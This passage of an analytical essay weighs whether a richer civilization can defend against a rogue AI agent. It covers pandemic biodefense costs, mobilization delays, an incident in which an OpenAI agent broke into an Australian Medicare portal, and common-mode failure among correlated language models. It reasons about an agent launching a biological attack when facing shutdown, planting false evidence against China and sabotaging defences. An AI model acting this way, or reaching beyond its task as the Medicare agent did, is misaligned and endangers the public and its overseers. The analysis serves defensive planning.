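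Vaccines are hard to develop fast enough to keep up with such growth. The 100 Days Mission, which the G7 countries backed in 2021, aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. A disease that doubled every three days could double 33 times in that period, enough in principle for one case to become more than eight billion. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt notes that the omicron variant of COVID-19 infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days of being sequenced. He expects a disease released in several airports at once to spread considerably faster.

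The target would be more useful if other measures slowed the disease first. If they lengthened the doubling time to ten days, cases would double only ten times in 100 days, from ten to about 10,000. A vaccine that arrived then could still protect nearly everyone.

A vaccine may also fail to reach people once it exists. Agarwal and colleagues report that 86 countries had vaccinated less than 40% of their people by the end of 2021, a year after the first vaccines became available. Aid for low-income countries was still about $15 billion short in 2022, around a thousandth of the output the world was losing.

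### Whether an attack is really cheap

Esvelt says that advances in biotechnology have put many viruses within reach of skilled individuals at low cost. He feared that on current trends tens of thousands of people would be able to start a pandemic within a decade. If so, an attack would cost many orders of magnitude less than the damage it caused. But he also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet credibly identified a virus likely to cause a new pandemic, so his forecast depended on someone doing so.

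The budget for materials also doesn't account for the risk of failure. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had plenty of money and trained scientists on its staff. A virologist with graduate training started its biological weapons program in 1990 and worked for the cult until his arrest in 1995, but the program failed. The cult used a chemical weapon in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000.

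The estimated cost of a successful attack should therefore account for the skill it requires. If a program has a one in a hundred chance of working, an attacker has to pay for a hundred programs, on average, to get one success. Even a hundredfold increase would leave an attack much cheaper than a pandemic. The need for skill mainly makes successful attacks rarer, which matters more to the defenders than the cost ratio does.

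Aum is only one old case. Esvelt thinks that someone with the same education and resources would find the work much easier today, because published methods have become more reliable and need less expertise. Other biologists put more weight on tacit knowledge, the practical skills that people learn by doing laboratory work and find hard to write down.

AI could lower this barrier by answering a beginner's questions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that stood in for some of the skills involved in working with viruses. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the central tasks, compared with five of the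 76 without it.

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. Combining the results of all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before getting stuck. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

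Tests done on computers have given different results, perhaps largely because they require no hands-on work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners with access to several AI models did better than experts on several sets of biology problems. Stephen Turner, a data scientist who has worked in biodefense for many years, warns in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) that what such tests measure is far from an estimate of real danger.

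Bad advice may also be part of the explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, studied the conversations from the laboratory trial and found that the models had often been wrong. Models released in 2026 gave more accurate advice, which might have helped some of the people who failed, so the trial is weaker evidence about current AI. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026), a group of laboratory scientists argues that governments should not rely on inexperience to keep people safe. It is uncertain how much the barrier has fallen, because nobody has yet published a laboratory trial of the same size with late-2026 models.

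A rogue agent would be in roughly the same position as the AI in that trial. It might know more than any biologist, but somebody else would have to do the work. Automated laboratories could eventually change this. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan experiments and run the equipment. People still had to build it, restock it and deal with some of its breakdowns.

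### Delay, detect and defend

Esvelt proposes to delay attacks by making them harder, to find outbreaks sooner and to stop people from becoming infected. He would make attacks harder by keeping dangerous findings out of public view, requiring suppliers to screen orders and making laboratories insure against catastrophic accidents. He thinks these policies would cost governments almost nothing. They would also make attacks more expensive, whereas vaccines and masks only reduce the damage.

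He wants laboratories to sequence all the genetic material in wastewater from airports and aircraft every day. A computer would look for any sequence that was becoming exponentially more common, so the system could detect a disease that nobody had seen before. He estimates that a thorough worldwide system would cost a couple of billion dollars a year. If it gave 15 days' extra warning of the outbreak described earlier, it would reduce the number of cases at the time of the warning by a factor of 32. Governments would lose that benefit if they spent 15 days deciding whether to believe the warning.

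Defense starts with protecting the workers who keep society running. Esvelt calculates that just over 10% of Americans work in food, water, energy, policing, healthcare and critical manufacturing. He wants them to have comfortable respirators that work without training. Stockpiling enough for a seventh of the population, and planning how to deliver them, should cost less than $300 a person. For the United States, that comes to about $15 billion if the figure is per worker, or $100 billion if it is per resident. Even the higher figure is 1% of the lowest estimate of what COVID-19 cost the country.

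This plan serves the Survival premise as well as Conversion, because a society that keeps its power stations and hospitals running can withstand an outbreak it failed to prevent. In 2022, however, the respirators Esvelt had in mind still had to be developed, and he expected that only governments could buy enough of them.

### Stacking several measures

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more ambitious argument in *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases by 2030. Buterin objects that it gives the leading AI enormous new powers but leaves everyone else's defenses about where they are now. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, the second-strongest should be able to put filters, lamps and sensors in buildings.

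He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, that telling people immediately when they are infected could cut it threefold, and that strengthening the immune system could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut the spread 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), which is within his overall estimate of 10 to 20.

Much smaller reductions can stop an outbreak. The reproduction number is the average number of people each infected person infects. If it is 3, then 100 cases lead to 300 new ones, then 900, then 2,700. Cutting transmission fourfold brings the number down to 0.75, so 100 cases lead to 75, then 56, then 42, and the outbreak infects about 400 people in all, including the first 100. Halving transmission would leave the number at 1.5, and the outbreak would keep growing.

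For the most contagious diseases, where each case might otherwise infect 15 people, the 18-fold cut at the top of Buterin's range would lower the reproduction number to about 0.8 and shrink the outbreak, but the tenfold cut at the bottom would lower it only to 1.5, so the outbreak would keep growing. His figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone.

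Uneven adoption would harm the plan more. If each of the three measures covers only half of the situations in which people infect one another, and the gaps fall at random, cleaner air reduces transmission to 62.5% of its former level, early warning to 67% and stronger immunity to 83%. Together they cut transmission by a factor of 2.9 instead of 18. Cases of a disease with a reproduction number of 3 would still increase, though very slowly.

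Air cleaning may also be expensive. Esvelt favors lamps whose ultraviolet light kills germs but barely penetrates human skin. In 2022 they cost $10,000–20,000 a year for every 100 square meters, or $1,000–2,000 per worker if ten people work in that space. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infections cost the American economy about $2,000 per worker each year, so at those prices the lamps would have to prevent between half and all of that loss to pay for themselves. He expected cheaper lamps to solve this problem. He also wanted more safety studies, and noted that nobody had tested how much the lamps reduced transmission between people.

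### What protection is worth

These programs could easily fail Nitze's test, which requires a defense to cost less than the attack it counters. They may still be worth funding because they could prevent such a large loss. The Institute for Progress estimates that even a fairly mild future pandemic would cost the United States $5 trillion, so reducing the chance of one by a single percentage point is worth at least $50 billion. Esvelt's detection system would be worth $2 billion a year if it cut the annual chance of a pandemic by 0.04 percentage points.

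Agarwal and colleagues asked for $15 billion in grants in 2022 and $10 billion a year after that to fight pandemics worldwide. COVID-19 cost $13.8 trillion in lost output, so spending $10 billion a year is worthwhile if it lowers the annual chance of a similar pandemic by at least about 0.07 percentage points.

Spending on the response can also have high returns, depending on the circumstances. Cutler and Summers assumed that 5% of people tested were infected and calculated that testing 100,000 people for $6 million would find about 5,000 infections. Isolating those people would prevent about 2,750 further infections, and avoiding the resulting deaths and severe illness would be worth $176 million, about 30 times the cost. If only 0.5% were infected, the same tests would return about three times their cost. A simple calculation of this kind therefore undervalues testing early in an outbreak,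 when almost every test comes back negative but stopping the outbreak would do the most good.

A civilization with far more money than the attacker can therefore afford good biological defenses. But many of them take years to develop and install, and spending more after the first cases appear cannot recover the days already lost.

### Whether an agent would harm itself

A rogue agent that still relied on human technicians would have a reason not to start a pandemic. Energy workers make up only 0.4% of the American population by Esvelt's count. If enough of them died or stayed home, the agent could lose its power supply.

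Let *V* be the value to the agent of carrying on as it is, and *W* the value of a world in which its opponents can no longer resist. Let *s* be the probability that an attack defeats them, and *k* the probability that the agent's machines keep running afterward. If a failed attack leads to the agent's destruction, attacking is worthwhile only when

*s* × *k* × *W* > *V*

Suppose *W* is 100, *V* is 20 and *s* is one half. If the agent depends on human technicians and *k* is 0.1, an attack is worth 5 and the agent does better to wait. If robots could run power stations and replace broken chips, *k* might rise to 0.9, and an attack would be worth 45.

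Buterin relies on *s* instead. He admits that a biological war against a powerful AI would be extremely dangerous even with all his measures in place. But he thinks a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already has a good position in the world, because it would have a lot to lose. In the example, stronger defenses that cut *s* from 0.5 to 0.2 would lower the value of attacking to 18 for the agent with robots, just below the value of waiting. His argument assumes that the AI cannot disable everyone's defenses by hacking them or persuade people that they don't need any.

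Deterrence is weakest against an agent with little to lose. If defenders are about to find it and shut it down, *V* is close to zero and even a poor chance of success may look worthwhile. Deterrence could also fail if an agent misjudges how much it depends on people, or has goals that do not require it to survive. Esvelt similarly thinks that governments can be deterred, partly because they cannot confine a pandemic to their enemies, but that people who want mass death cannot be deterred.

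An agent's dependence on human labor therefore protects people only temporarily. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent takes over humanoid robots before it attacks, so that it can later rebuild the infrastructure it needs. Defenders could watch for this by tracking how many power stations, chip factories and repair depots can operate without people.

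## Resources that exist and resources that are ready

A defender with more than enough resources to stop an attack may still act too late. The Timing premise is that enough of the defenders' resources are in place before a rogue agent does decisive harm. Mobilized resources are those the defenders can already use when an attack comes. Latent resources could be used for defense, but their owners are using them for something else or have not built them yet.

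The distinction comes from writing about war. In *War Potential of Nations*, Knorr (1956) studied the strength countries hold in reserve, which he thought depended on their economies, their will to fight and the skill of their administrators. In a later encyclopedia article, *Military Power Potential*, he divided military power into forces ready for immediate use and the ability to produce more. He noted that the ability to produce more adds to a country's strength only if the country has time to mobilize it.

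Comparing total resources can therefore mislead. In 1939 the American economy was more than twice as large as Germany's, but the United States built about 2,100 military aircraft that year and Germany built about 8,300. Aircraft production reflected the relative size of the two economies much better by 1944, the war's last full year, when the United States built 96,000 and Germany about 40,000.

Knorr called the world wars contests of attrition, which the coalitions with more people and industry won. He expected a large nuclear war to be over within days, so only forces that existed beforehand would matter. A 1948 U.S. Naval Institute article had already warned Americans: "We shall not be given time to mobilize before we are at war." Drexler and Barak's argument is much stronger if a conflict with a rogue agent would resemble the world wars rather than a nuclear exchange.

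### A thousand to one, and too late

Before latent resources can stop an attack, defenders have to detect it, work out who is behind it, choose a response, reallocate resources from other work or produce new ones, and deploy them where they are needed. With mobilized resources, defenders can skip only the reallocation or production.

A simple model shows how much these delays matter. Let *A* be the amount of defense that would stop the attack on the day it begins, and suppose this amount doubles every *d* days. If the defenders can field *M* units after a total delay of *T* days, they stop the attack if

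*M* ≥ *A* × 2^(*T*/*d*)

Suppose a rogue agent has one unit of resources and the defenders have 1,000, but only 0.01% of the defenders' resources, a tenth of a unit, are ready. Stopping the attack on the first day would take one unit of defense. The amount needed doubles every five days and can grow far beyond what the agent owns.

| Stage | Days it takes | Day it ends | Units needed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
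| Detection | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Attribution | 10 | 30 | 64 |
| Decision | 5 | 35 | 128 |
| Production | 20 | 55 | 2,048 |
| Deployment | 5 | 60 | 4,096 |

The defenders have too few resources ready even on the first day. The other 999.9 units arrive on day 60, when the defenders need 4,096, so they lose despite having 1,000 times the agent's resources.

Doubling the defenders' resources would give them only five more days. Faster detection would help much more. If they noticed the attack on day 5 instead of day 20, all their resources would arrive by day 45, when 512 units would be enough. If they also had 10% of their resources ready, they could deploy those 100 units on day 25 without waiting for production, when they would need only 32.

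Real attacks rarely keep growing at a fixed rate. An agent that breaks into computers will run out of easy targets, so defenders who lose the first two months might still recover. But the model overestimates the defenders' chances when an attack does all its damage at once, because latent resources are then useful only for rebuilding.

### How long factories took

The American aircraft industry is a famous example of fast mobilization, and it still took years.

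| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft built | 2,100 | 6,000 | 19,000 | 48,000 | 86,000 | 96,000 |

In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for an industry that could build 50,000 planes a year. Annual output did not pass that number until 1943. British and French orders gave manufacturers an early start by paying for new factory space before the United States entered the war. The government then financed many more plants, and in early 1942 it stopped civilian car production, which freed workers and machines. But companies still had to build factories, obtain machine tools and train people who had never made an aircraft. Ford started work on its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 but did not reach the intended rate of about one bomber an hour there until 1944. The United States had this much time partly because it had an ocean on each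 side and allies who were already fighting.

Artillery shells are much simpler than bombers, but the United States has struggled to make more of them since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reports that monthly output of the standard 155 mm shell rose from 14,500 at the time of the invasion to 40,000 in June 2025. The Army wanted to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025, but Defense Daily's *Army's Goal To Build 100,000 155mm Rounds Per Month Delayed To Mid-2026* reports that it moved the date to mid-2026, a delay a spokesman blamed on supply chains and raw materials. By March 2026, output had slipped to 36,000 a month, according to a study by the Pentagon's inspector general reported in Army Times (2026). After four years, the Army had achieved a quarter of the increase it planned.

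The Army fell short even though it spent $4.5 billion on producing these shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026). The main cause was a $469 million plant in Mesquite, Texas, which had not made a single shell that met the Army's specifications. Without it, the Army could not get enough metal shell bodies, so extra capacity to fill shells with explosives was of little use. Roaten reports in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding* that production of explosives and propellants was also slow to start. The Mesquite plant's operator has since agreed to finish the work with its own money, according to Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026).

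In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within 12 months, but it had delivered only about half by the deadline and reached the million around the end of 2024. Stocks were low after decades of small orders, factories had export contracts to fill, and explosives were scarce. Manufacturers were also reluctant to build new production lines without long-term orders. Drawing on existing stocks made the first deliveries faster but left fewer shells for later ones.

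The American aircraft program grew 23-fold in its first three years, while shell output grew about 2.5-fold in four years. The main difference seems to be how far each government was willing to disrupt the rest of the economy. A rogue agent that avoided causing an obvious emergency might therefore face defenses that expand at a rate closer to that of shell output. Defenders have had similar trouble increasing the production of missile interceptors.

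### Ninety-two days

A 2026 breach by an OpenAI agent is a measured example of slow detection and notification. On June 19, the internal agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

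| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks in and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirm that the flaw is real | 88 |
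| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It sent the email 29 days later, to an inbox for tips from the public. The agency's staff checked that inbox once a day, and a weekend passed before they began testing the reported flaw.

In the model's terms, an attack that doubled every five days would have grown about 100,000-fold in the 83 days before OpenAI wrote to the agency. This attack did not grow, and OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or kept its access. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). People would probably have noticed a more destructive attack sooner. But OpenAI owned this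 agent and had records of its actions, whereas an agent running on stolen servers would leave no such records with a company willing to report it.

Australia now plans to create an AI regulator that could penalize companies for not reporting security incidents "rapidly". That would shorten delays like the 29 days between OpenAI's record and its email, but it would not help a company notice an incident.

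### Not knowing who attacked

Governments also have to decide whom to respond to. RAND, an American research organization, studied this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, which began in spring 2025. About 50 people took part, including 17 current or former government officials. Participants played senior members of the US National Security Council and had to recommend a response to the president.

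In the first turn, participants learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories.

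In the first turn, the response participants favored depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue agent would call for even closer cooperation, because the United States and China would have to lock down their networks quickly to stop it from spreading. Participants thought it would be very difficult to mobilize against China and ask for its help at the same time.

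A mistake at this stage could do more harm than wasting the time spent on it. If the United States threatened China over an attack by a rogue agent, it might need weeks to repair relations before the two could work together. An agent that understood this could leave false evidence pointing to China. Waiting for certainty is also risky, since in the model a ten-day delay makes the attack four times as hard to stop.

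Participants looked for actions that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Governments can start on these before they know who is responsible.

They also did not know how to carry out some of their ideas. In every run, they wanted to shut down vulnerable machines but were unsure which ones were at risk or whether the government could shut them down. Many of the machines belonged to private companies, and some came from abroad. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks that officials would need to organize a response. Many participants thought that by the second turn an effective response might be nearly impossible.

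That pessimism is partly due to the scenario, in which the agents spread around the world before anyone could act. The organizers also revealed the attacker's identity after a week, so the exercise did not test how long attribution would take. The exercise is better evidence of what officials would lack in such a crisis than of who would win.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found similar gaps in real procedures. It reports that AI companies and governments have no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, that they disagree about which warning signs matter, and that outsiders do little to check the developers' own monitoring. Without a threshold, officials may spend the first days of an incident arguing about whether it is an emergency.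 Somani and colleagues recommend agreed criteria, regular drills and perhaps mandatory reporting. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it.

Some of this preparation has begun. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes three severity classes so that officials can match the response to the danger. In the United States, the think tank CNAS (2025) found that the government's AI Action Plan was still a high-level blueprint that left open questions about who had authority to act.

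### Whether compute is different

Proponents of the resource argument can reply that shells and bombers are poor comparisons. A chip used to answer customers' questions today can be used to search for software flaws tomorrow, and nobody has to build a factory first. Knorr thought that a country could mobilize faster if its civilian products resembled what its military needed and if it could shift production easily. Compute meets both conditions better than almost anything else. Cloud companies routinely move work between machines, so an owner could probably reassign much of a running data center within hours.

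If reallocation took one day instead of 20 in the earlier example, the defenders' resources would arrive on day 41, when they would need about 294 units. They could then win by committing 30% of what they had. Reallocating this quickly would also help against a newly escaped agent, since a tenth of the AI compute running at the end of 2025 was 10,000 times what such an agent might start with.

But the change shortens only one stage. In the example, detection, attribution and decision still take a total of 35 days. The owners of the data centers would also have to agree to drop paying customers, including some hospitals and banks, or a government would have to order them to. If officials suspected that the agent was inside some of the data centers, they would want to isolate those centers, which would reduce the compute available for defense. Officials would also have to trust the AI systems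 they ran on the reassigned chips.

Much of what the reassigned compute produced would have to wait for slower work, such as installing software fixes or manufacturing vaccines. New power equipment and respirators have to come from factories. Manual controls and physical shutdown switches, which some RAND participants wanted, have to be installed before the crisis. Reassigned compute is therefore most useful for defensive work that is mostly computation, such as monitoring networks or tracing stolen accounts.

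### Preparing before there is an enemy

To reduce all of these delays, Drexler proposes preparing in advance, while no dangerous agent exists to interfere. In the model, preparation increases the share of resources that are ready and shortens every stage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a related plan for rivalry between states. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter fast-changing military AI, whatever course the technology takes.

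A standing reserve of compute has to be paid for before an attack happens. A reserve of 1% of the AI compute running at the end of 2025 would be a thousand times what a newly escaped agent might have, and renting it would cost about $2.5 billion a year. A large government could easily afford that, but a company that set aside its own chips would lose revenue while its competitors got the same protection for free. Governments could buy the reserve or require every large owner to contribute, much as Barak wants developers to devote a fixed share of compute to safety.

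Voters may not support even a modest program against an enemy nobody has seen. Knorr observed that some peaceful societies mobilize strongly, but only after sufficient provocation. Defenses with everyday uses are easier to justify. For example, better software security also stops ordinary criminals, while a stockpile of manual controls for power stations might sit unused for decades.

Preparations also go out of date. ASD's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), from the security agencies of five allied countries, warns that AI can make assumptions about cyber risk outdated within months. A reserve therefore needs new chips and new models, as well as frequent drills to find serious faults that may not be visible in a plan on paper. The Mesquite plant had funding, a contractor and an opening ceremony, but it could not make a usable shell. Drexler's later proposal is open to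 the same problem because only the plans would be ready in advance. It would also be too slow in the 60-day example, since even the fastest deployment he expects would take months. The proposal works only if the danger grows slowly or there is a long warning.

A hidden agent could be preparing at the same time. Suppose the defenders raise their ready resources from 0.1 units to 10 within a year, while the agent's preparations raise the defense needed on the first day of an attack from one unit to five. The defenders begin the year with a tenth of what they need and end it with twice what they need, so the delay favors them. But an agent that noticed the buildup would have a reason to attack early in the year.

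A hidden rogue agent could also try to take part in the defenders' preparations. If it controlled some of the AI services that designed and ran the defenses, it could leave weaknesses in the new systems or learn exactly how they worked, and every system the defenders added might help it. Defenders cannot confirm that their preparation is unopposed, because they cannot tell a well-hidden agent from no agent at all. They can limit the damage by having separate teams check each system and by keeping some controls that work without AI.

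## When backup systems fail together

Defenders who prepare well will still miss some attacks. The Survival premise is that society can absorb the ones that get through, largely because a rich civilization has more than one of almost everything it needs. If a rogue agent shuts down one power station, others can keep working, but only if the same attack doesn't shut them down too.

Redundancy means having more than one system able to do a job. People often confuse it with diversity, spare capacity and quick recovery. A hospital with two diesel generators for backup power has redundancy. If one of them burns natural gas, the hospital also has diversity, so a contaminated delivery of diesel can't stop both. If the generators can supply more power than the hospital normally uses, it has spare capacity and can take patients from elsewhere. If a mechanic on site keeps spare parts, the hospital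 can recover quickly, perhaps in an hour instead of a week.

### One in a million or one in 2,000

Suppose three systems can each do the same job, and each has a 1% chance of failing when people need it. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

A common-mode failure is the failure of several backup systems at once from a shared cause. Engineers' simplest way to allow for it is the beta-factor model. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, the model assumes that a shared cause stops every system in the group at the same time. Let *p* be the chance that any one system fails, and *β* (beta) the fraction of its failures that have a shared cause. The chance that all *n* systems fail is then roughly

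*β* × *p* + ((1 − *β*) × *p*)^*n*

If three backup systems each have a 1% chance of failing, and a fraction *β* = 5% of failures have a shared cause that stops all three, the chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.01, or one in 2,000. The chance that three separate failures coincide is less than one in a million, which is small enough to ignore. The three systems therefore fail together about 500 times as often as they would if they were independent. Adding seven more of the same kind would make almost no difference, because the shared cause would stop all ten, but halving *β* would halve the chance that they all fail together.

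The model overestimates the risk when a shared cause stops only some of the systems. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that risk studies of American nuclear plants mostly use more detailed models, which give separate probabilities for two, three or more failures.

All of these models are too optimistic when the attacker is intelligent, because they estimate how often a shared cause of failure occurs by chance, while an attacker looks for one. Suppose it costs $1 million to find a way to disable a control system. An attacker must spend $3 million to disable three systems that run different programs, but only $1 million if all three run the same one. Once the attacker has found the flaw in that shared program, the chance of losing all three systems is close to 100%, even if they have never failed together before.

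### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its attack-detection software. A rule in the update checked 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed. The software loaded early during startup, so many machines crashed again whenever their owners restarted them.

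CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. By then it had reached 8.5 million machines, under 1% of all Windows computers (Doan and Day, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*, 2024). The failure still grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut people off from banks and healthcare (TRT World, *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices*, 2024). A Microsoft vice president explained that many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services (Gately, *Global IT Outage Impacts 8.5 Million Devices*, 2024).

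CrowdStrike couldn't simply send a repair to computers that would not start. Microsoft released a tool that staff could carry to each machine on a USB stick, and TechTarget reports that reinstalling everything might be the only solution for some machines. At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers would take about 1,000 person-years.

In *Four lessons Microsoft customers can learn from the CrowdStrike meltdown*, Foley (2024) expected the full cleanup to take weeks or even months, but most of it went faster. CrowdStrike said that by July 29 the number of Windows machines running its software had returned to about 99% of its level before the update. Delta Air Lines, one of the slowest companies to recover, canceled about 7,000 flights and put its losses at $500 million. Parametrix, which analyzes insurance risks, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft,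 lost $5.4 billion.

Society absorbed the failure, which is some evidence for the Survival premise. But a single defensive product caused the crashes, and companies that had bought backup computers and protected them with the same product lost both their main and backup machines. The vendor withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes. A rogue agent that took control of such an update system would not withdraw its update, and it could erase data as well as crash machines.

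An easy precaution is to send each update to a few machines first. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and stopped when they crashed, it would have disabled about 85,000 computers. But this precaution takes time, and companies are trying to install security updates faster because AI has made attackers faster.

### Whether diversity is worth its price

Dan Geer and six colleagues argued in the 2003 report *CyberInsecurity* that Microsoft's dominance was dangerous because a single flaw could expose most of the world's computers. They compared this to a monoculture in farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop.

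Critics reply that software diversity costs more and gives attackers more ways to get in. Suppose each program has an independent 10% chance of containing a serious flaw that an attacker finds this year. The table compares a country that uses one program everywhere with a country that uses three, each on a third of its computers.

| | One program | Three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least some computers are open to attack | 10% | 27% |
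| Chance that all computers are open to attack | 10% | 0.1% |
| Average share of computers open to attack | 10% | 10% |

Diversity makes small losses more common and total losses much rarer. This helps keep hospitals open if the country can manage with a third of its computers, but it is a bad way to protect a secret file that every computer holds, because the attacker needs only one copy. Survival is mostly like the hospital case, so the critics' point that diversity gives attackers more ways in matters less here than in a contest where a single breach is enough for the attacker to win.

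Backup systems can be expensive. The United States keeps nuclear weapons on submarines, bombers and land-based missiles, and the public justification is that no single attack could destroy them all. The Cato Institute (2013), a libertarian think tank, estimated that using only submarines would save roughly $20 billion a year. It also argued that the armed services built these weapons while competing with one another, and that the justification came later.

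In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the quick comparison with monoculture in farming and conclude that relying on one algorithm is less of a problem than critics suppose. But they discuss decisions such as hiring and lending, where the main worry is unfair treatment. A defender has to worry that an opponent will search for a single flaw that would make every decision go wrong.

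### Whether different AI models make different mistakes

A defense made of thousands of AI services may be much less diverse than it looks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market for language models that businesses build into their own software.

Even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Errors were more alike between models from the same company, and also between highly accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from a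 company called Writer gave the same answer to over 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups. The researchers also found that a model gave more generous grades to models that made similar mistakes. Drexler's proposal to have some AI systems criticize the plans of others would work less well if the critics had this bias.

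*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) disputes how much these results show. Two models with nothing in common will often fail on the same questions if those questions are hard for everyone. When Jo and colleagues allowed for difficulty, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they could judge difficulty only by how many models got a question wrong, so they could not tell whether the questions were hard or all the models shared a blind spot. OpenAI's models also seemed unrelated to one another when Jo and colleagues analyzed them alone, but similar when they added models from other companies.

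An attack that every model misses gets through whether the models share a blind spot or the attack is hard to recognize. The explanation matters to a defender mainly in choosing a remedy, because adding a different model would help only if the models share a blind spot.

Answering multiple-choice questions is very different from defending a computer network. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used a more practical task. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people at two universities separately wrote the same missile-defense program, and the programs failed together far more often than chance predicted. In the repeat, AI agents wrote the programs, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight programs passed a first test, and the researchers ran each of them on a million cases. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases,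 against 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many had made the same geometry error, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

Redundancy still helped, cutting the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for programs voting in groups of three. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Two programs could outvote the third when it made an unusual mistake, but voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three shared.

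Choosing dissimilar models can slightly reduce the risk that backups fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how differently 38 models write by testing how well their answers compressed together. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other equally capable groups.

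Buying from several companies is a less reliable method, according to Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, because their models may have learned from the same public code. Ghanem considers one AI that writes a program and a second that checks it. Let *b* be the chance that the first introduces a flaw, and *t* the chance that the second misses it. Both vary from task to task, and the average chance that a flaw escapes is

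average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*

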